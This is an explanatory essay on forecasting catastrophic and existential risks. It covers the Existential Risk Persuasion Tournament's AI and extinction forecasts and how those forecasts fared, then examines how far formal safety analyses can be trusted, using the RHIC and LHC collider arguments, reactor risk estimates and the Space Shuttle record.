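The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast privately. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth, each team saw what the other teams had said. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

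The organisers spent about six months defining the questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. They could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, so they paid for other things, including arguments that teammates found useful and accurate guesses about what other participants would say.

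The median forecasts for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and those for particular causes come from Karger. For AI and nuclear war, the expert column shows only forecasts by specialists in the relevant field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
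| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which scientists have data going back millions of years. They also gave similar answers about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, which anyone can estimate from how often it has done so. They disagreed most about risks with no past cases to count. Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a factor of nearly fifty. Karger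 says that there were only about ten experts on nuclear war.

People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. These dangers are partly linked, since a war could speed up dangerous research, but the pattern would be hard to explain by knowledge of AI alone. It suggests that people's general beliefs about how fragile the world is strongly influenced their answers.

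Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of argument. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6 per cent to 3, and the superforecasters' from 0.5 per cent to 0.38. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight even on this change, because there was other news about AI at the time. The researchers think the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed and were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme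 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

There are more ordinary explanations too. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He thought the organisers should have concentrated the discussion on the few most important questions instead of spreading it over too many. Another participant complained in a comment under the institute's announcement that most colleagues' notes seemed hasty and that feedback often took more than a week. Karger recalls one exchange that stalled after an expert cited a philosopher's published estimate and a superforecaster answered that this was only an opinion.

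The experts were also not typical of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter adds that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed for the months of discussion may have been more worried about extinction to begin with.

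The institute then ran a longer study with a smaller group of 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. One side put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the other put it at 0.1 per cent. Karger thinks the two sides understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. The participants expected the best one they found to close about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

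Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. A reader who saw only the figures of 25 and 0.1 per cent might think the sceptics considered AI harmless.

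### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tests cover mathematics problems (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

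| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would make all of them. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that technology will always move faster than forecasters think.

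Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

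This looks like Meehl's result again, but the rules had an advantage because many of the questions chosen were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens. The result supports starting a forecast from the present trend, but it is a poor reason to conclude that a catastrophe is unlikely.

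The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave the tournament's AI estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that domain experts forecast less well. That argument is now much less convincing, because the two groups tied overall and, on the AI questions, the experts had given more probability to what happened.

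That doesn't show that the experts' 3 per cent is right, because 38 questions are few and predicting a test score is a different task from predicting whether AI will kill everyone. Karger had warned in the 2024 interview that the early results might not separate the two sides, because people who disagreed about the long run often made similar forecasts for the next few years. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

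### One in X

The tournament's estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In the institute's survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million once people had seen examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

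The researchers changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. In titotal's view, both versions may pull people towards particular numbers, because percentages in everyday life are mostly between 1 and 99, while people meet "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and lightning. The examples did have some effect. When the researchers later removed the least likely ones, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these respondents may have been very badly calibrated, or may have meant only that the risk was very low.

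So neither of the general public's medians is a usable estimate of the risk. People in senior positions may also give numbers that don't match what they mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent, five times the median of the tournament's AI experts.

This experiment doesn't show whether the experts and superforecasters would also change their answers. As of Karger's interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on them. An institute employee argued in the comments under its announcement that the effect would be smaller for them, because the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the original effect was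 a factor of several hundred thousand. If the superforecasters' answers fell by only a factor of a thousand, their estimate for AI would be about 1 in 260,000.

Some evidence supports the employee's view. Both groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000, so using percentages did not prevent them from giving very small numbers when they thought the evidence justified them. But the public's 2 per cent for AI, which was so easy to shift, lies between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. Karger says this should give pause to anyone who relies on those answers.

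### Could a track record expose the error?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if some forecasters exaggerate small risks, detecting this from their records would take an impossible number of forecasts. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 per cent. They ask how many questions each would have to answer before there was a 95 per cent chance that F had the better score.

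Their main calculation uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to an event that occurs scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11, and one who gave 10 per cent scores about −2.3. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F's average advantage is proportional to ε², where ε is G's lower limit, here 0.01. The advantage is so small because only 1 per cent of the questions have a true probability below the limit, and on those the two forecasts are still close. Each forecaster's score also varies a great deal by luck. The number of questions needed to detect this advantage is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁴. Here 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million, and including the constant factors gives about two billion questions.

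But they assume that F and G answer different questions, so one may get an easier set. In a tournament, both can answer the same questions. F and G then give the same answer and get the same score on every question with a true probability above 1 per cent, so luck on those questions cancels out and only the remaining questions affect the comparison.

On one of those questions, with a true probability p below ε, F scores better than G by about ε − p if the event does not happen, and worse by ln(ε/p) if it does. Averaged over all questions, including those on which the forecasters agree, the first effect raises F's score relative to G's by ε²/2 per question and the second lowers it by ε²/4, which leaves F with a net advantage of ε²/4. The variance of the difference in scores is also about ε²/4, and nearly all of it comes from the few occasions when an unlikely event happens.

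After N questions, F is ahead by Nε²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of (ε/2)√N. For a 95 per cent chance that F is ahead, the average lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

Nε²/4 = 1.645 × (ε/2)√N, so N = 10.8/ε².

With ε at 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions. (The true figure is nearer 140,000, because so few of the unlikely events would happen that the normal curve is an imperfect fit.) The other common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it requires about a trillion separate questions, but with shared questions it requires about 81,000, a number similar to that for the logarithmic score.

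Shared questions therefore make the test thousands of times easier, but still far too hard. It would take more than 600 tournaments of 172 questions each, and only 38 of the original 172 questions had answers after three years. About 1,100 questions would be enough if they were all about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, but the organisers would need to know in advance which events those were. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 108,000 questions, all about events rarer than that.

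Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. In the thought experiment, G typically says 1 per cent when the true probability is about half that. Suppose instead that a forecaster says 1 per cent for events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In fact, almost certainly none would happen, so the forecasts would look too high after 300 questions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they write that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

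Researchers can run that kind of test on deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, for which there are good statistics. Karger's colleagues have begun such experiments to find out which ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events. Researchers can't run the test on human extinction, because it is a single event that can't be repeated. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent over the AI experts' 3 per cent by a factor of only 1.03. And a forecaster who is well calibrated about lightning has learned from causes of death that kill about the same number of people every year. That regularity is Kahneman and Klein's first condition, and the one that a new technology is least likely to meet.

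## How far can a formal analysis of a rare catastrophe be trusted?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculation of the chance of a catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Estimates derived from physics or engineering data still look like a safer guide than other forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check against a track record. In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, three physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion a year. Someone deciding whether to switch on the collider also has to allow for the chance that the physicists have made a mistake.

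### When the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. There are two ways for X to happen: with A true or with A false. These exclude each other, so the chance of X is the sum of their chances. The chance that X and A are both true is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of X if A is true, which mathematicians write as P(X|A). The same goes for "not A", and so:

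P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument very solid might still allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the just under one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong.

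The correction matters only when the reported figure is very small. If the report had given 10 per cent, the same two doubts would have changed it to 9.99 per cent. Doubt about an argument can therefore lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Even a proof that something is impossible makes only the first term zero.

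Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed at one in a thousand, based on how often journals retract papers. The raw retraction rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. On the other hand, physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a report on a possible global catastrophe gets more scrutiny than most papers.

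No such statistics exist for P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this probability could be tiny. The next table varies only this probability, keeping the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
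|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The thousandfold increase therefore depends on a number that somebody has to judge. Using the formula turns a formal analysis into a rough estimate, but leaving out the second term is also a judgement. Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own argument too. If there were a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning was wrong and that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported one.

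### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory consists of general laws or background assumptions, and the model applies them to the case. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's law of gravity, and the model would include the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and a decision about which other planets to take into account. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculation is correct.

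Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used Imperial units and another expected metric ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they know a mistake can kill. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

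The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of a bad model. The designers at Los Alamos were among the best-qualified people in the world on the subject, and they knew what was at stake. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

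A wrong theory is the hardest failure to guard against. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Its real age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, an earlier Practical Ethics post about the Large Hadron Collider, Ord imagines asking physicists of that period whether an experiment could curve space and time. They would have said there was no chance. Ord adds that today's physicists know their theories are incomplete, because relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and that they use colliders to explore the conditions in which this matters.

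### The cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashed gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999 the press took up three fears about it. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might disturb it and start a bubble of destruction that spread at the speed of light. Or a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet.

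In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory to dismiss these fears. For a dangerous strangelet to form, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and be negatively charged, and collisions of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make them. They considered each condition unlikely. They also gave an argument from cosmic rays that needs less theory. These fast particles from space have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC. If none of the natural collisions destroyed the vacuum, the chance that RHIC would do so was at most about 2 in 10³⁶. For strangelets, they pointed to the Moon, which has survived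 some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

The figure of 2 in a billion a year comes from *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), which identified a gap in the argument about the Moon. A cosmic ray striking the Moon hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would fly onwards at close to the speed of light and probably break up in the rock. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these would drift among the gas until it formed a star, then convert the star into strange matter in an explosion like a supernova.

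Supernova counts put an upper limit on the chance that RHIC would make a slow strangelet. Let p be the chance that one RHIC-type collision makes one. From measurements of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues estimated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, which would have accumulated their strangelets over ten billion years, so about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars would explode because of them each year. A galaxy has fewer than five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers could hardly have missed a new kind that was half as common, at 0.0025 a year. That puts p below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was going to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ gold collisions a year, so its chance of making a slow strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year.

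Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the bound. Most mistakes would leave the Earth safe, so this does not make a disaster a million times more likely. But the bound is a poor guide to how safe the collider was until somebody has also considered what would happen if the argument failed.

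In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent plays devil's advocate and finds several such failures. If strangelets lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years, those in space would decay before they reached a star, but one made at RHIC might last long enough to do harm. Dar and colleagues also assumed that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. If the real limit were half that speed, the bound would be eight times weaker. Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point about decay, but replied that a property that undermines the astronomical evidence does not make dangerous strangelets more likely to form. This is a good answer because it addresses the probability of disaster if the astronomical argument fails, and the theoretical case against strangelets does not depend on the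 supernova evidence.

The physicists also misread their own numbers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complains that they treated an upper limit on the risk as proof of safety. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 2 in a billion a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 per cent. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 for the collider's whole lifetime as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase dropped after Kent criticised it. Even the bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years is compatible with an expected loss of 120 lives. One of the bounds in Kent's own 2003 paper was too high by a factor of two, and the error remained until a reader asked about it in 2015.

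### Evidence that only survivors can see

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a more basic problem with arguments from survival. However often planets are destroyed, any observer will be on one that has survived so far, so the Earth's long history is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. This problem, called an observation selection effect, is not limited to exotic physics. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes a similar point about the record of past catastrophes on Earth, which must be one that allowed intelligent observers to evolve.

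This weakens a safety argument less if we could have seen the disaster happen elsewhere. We can see supernovae in other galaxies without being harmed, so the problem has little effect on the strangelet bound. It is much worse for vacuum decay, because a bubble of decaying vacuum would travel at the speed of light and reach us at the same moment as the first sight of it. Every observer in the universe would see an intact vacuum, whether bubbles were common or not. The figure of 2 in 10³⁶ therefore came from evidence that people would have had either way.

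Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement based on when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If the vacuum often decayed, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such a disaster strikes a given place less than once in about a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to trigger such a disaster, they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

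The first published version of this correction was also flawed. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objects that most disasters can strike a planet only once it exists. Its chance of surviving the next few billion years is then the same whether it formed early or late, so when it formed is no evidence of how often such disasters happen. In a longer version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes, and they use the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, which could wipe out a region before its planets had formed. They kept the factor of a thousand, although Kent notes that the Brookhaven review, on its most cautious assumptions, supports only a factor of ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. None of this suggests that RHIC was dangerous. But careful physicists had overlooked a flaw in an important argument for years, and the first correction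 also had to be corrected, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of error look low.

### Layers of argument

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, the main worry was that it might create black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space allow a collider to make microscopic ones. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, give three reasons not to worry, and each later reason assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

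Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it, and none would prevent the decay of a black hole formed from ordinary particles.

If this is wrong and the black holes are stable, cosmic rays would have been making stable ones too, and most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. To be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge but not evaporate. Since both processes follow from the same quantum principles, it would be very odd for one to happen without the other.

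Suppose that it happens anyway. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to the familiar one. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow to a significant size. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, but many of these have lasted a billion years or more. These ranges overlap and so cover every possible value of the distance, which means the collider would not be a threat.

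Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is no significant risk but give no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the probability was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning must be far greater than that, so the figure is only the risk assuming that the reasoning is correct.

Ord and colleagues praise the layered structure because a disaster requires all the layers to fail. If each of three independent arguments has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. However, the arguments about evaporation and charge both depend on quantum theory. If those two always failed together, the chance would be one in 10,000. The white dwarf argument adds more security than another argument from quantum theory would, because it relies on the well-tested behaviour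 of matter on larger scales and the observed ages of stars. Later researchers can also extend it. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) did so for a proposed collider with several times the energy.

Ord and colleagues praised the safety analysis of the collider but did not think it should be the final word. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis is 1 in 10,000, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to put that chance so low without a substantial argument.

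A figure well below 0.15 per cent seems defensible from Giddings and Mangano's work, although it is still a judgement. Even if the work is mistaken about white dwarfs, a catastrophe would require extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes would have to form, remain stable and lose their charge. Most of these black holes would also leave the collision too fast for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

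### Can doubt ever go away?

Yudkowsky, who generally distrusts invented numbers, heard an early version of the argument at a conference. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he complains that it gave the false impression that more research could settle the matter. Once people accept the possibility that the analysis is wrong and that anything could then happen, "there is no possible physics paper that can ever get rid of it". He thought it 75 per cent likely that the speakers would have used the same numbers whatever physicists had published beforehand.

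Ord and colleagues agree that the doubt can never disappear, but reply that each independent argument reduces it. The black-hole case supports them, since three layers of argument are plainly better than one. But Yudkowsky has a point that they put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 mostly because of the general error rate in science, which a new paper on white dwarfs would barely change. He suggested debating the general rule of banning experiments whose safety nobody can prove with certainty. People would then think of more past cases, and of everything else that such a rule would prevent.

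The general rule could seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to cause a catastrophe, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two expected losses cancel out. The same reasoning does not apply to a collider, because people have described particular ways in which switching it on could end the world, and nobody has done the same for leaving it off.

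Cases are hard when somebody can describe a mechanism for catastrophe but has no evidence for it, since an imaginative person could find one for almost anything. Kent suggests that the risk is partly offset by the small chance that an experiment leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives. Both chances are guesses, so comparing them may not help much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the worry about such mechanisms as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of a huge loss dominates every decision. It adds that the worry has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

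RHIC delivered its last beams in February 2026. WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang* (2026) puts the total at more than 300 trillion collisions of all kinds. Physicists had expected the hot matter from the gold collisions to behave like a gas of weakly interacting particles, but it turned out to be a nearly perfect liquid (Dunlop and Fischer, *The many lives of RHIC*, 2026). An important expectation about the collisions was wrong and nothing terrible followed, which is a small piece of evidence that a mistake in physics usually does no harm. The collider's safe record is much less informative about the size of the risk, because safety was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody would be here to compare the estimates if the Earth had been destroyed.

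### Reactors

Engineers have formally estimated the risk of less extreme disasters, some of which have since happened often enough to test the estimates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full modern risk assessment of nuclear power, used fault trees and related methods to estimate that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of an accident that melted its core. In 1978 a review group for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved of the general method but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low.

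The first core-melt accident at a commercial plant happened the next year, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count these three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. They add that the first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000, which is ten times the study's figure.

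Three accidents are a small sample. Even if 1 in 20,000 had been correct everywhere, there was a 4 per cent chance of three or more by 2014. The higher rate of 1 in 2,000 also depends on stopping the count soon after Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor very unlike the American ones in the study. Counting damaged cores instead of accidents makes the record worse, though, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. It seems fair to say that the study's estimate was too low by a factor of somewhere between a few and ten.

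Benjamin and colleagues class Fukushima as a known type of risk, but not Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was happening, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl the staff took actions outside the scope of existing risk analyses. The rate for accidents of known type, 1 in 15,000, is close to the study's prediction, although that comparison depends on a single event. The engineers seem to have estimated the risks they considered reasonably well, and the main problem was the risks they left out.

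An omission of this kind makes an estimate too low by a fixed amount, not by a fixed factor. Here the amount was 1.5 in 10,000 a year, the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000. The original estimate was fairly high, so it was wrong by only a factor of four. If engineers had claimed a risk of one in a billion and overlooked the same accidents, they would have been wrong by a factor of about 150,000. Someone who concluded from the reactor record that formal analyses are generally right to within a factor of ten would therefore trust very small estimates too much.

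### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

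The managers' number did not come from a formal analysis. Feynman quotes a NASA document that contrasts the "numerical probability usage" of unmanned programmes with the "engineering judgment" of manned ones. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, but the managers set this record aside because those rockets had carried no people. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000.

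Feynman made a rough estimate of the risk of serious failure in the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half of that period and three in the second. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, so he guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per flight. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and management 1 in 100,000. The engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, which is consistent with Feynman's estimate but also with much lower ones.

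Calculation could also create false confidence. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights before a seal failed on Challenger. The erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a new bridge develops a crack a third of the way through a beam, it has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had fitted it to data that scattered by a factor of two above and below the curve.

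Several groups did produce numerical risk assessments of the Shuttle. The table compares some of them with what happened.

| Source | Chance of losing a Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, before 1986 | about 1 in 100 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Later NASA risk assessments | 1 in 90 to 1 in 234 |
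| Actual losses, 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |
| NASA's retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The engineers' rough figure was closer to the actual record than the managers' figure or the Wiggins analysis. If the managers had been right, the chance of two losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. The two early analyses differed by a factor of about 30 or more, so following stated rules did not guarantee agreement.

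In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) retrospectively estimated the risk of earlier flights by putting the knowledge from 30 years of flights into NASA's latest risk model. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They found that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown.

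Risk estimates made in hindsight may also be too high. An earlier press report on the NASA study, reposted by collectSPACE, gives a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. If those figures were right, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as it did. Either NASA was lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high.

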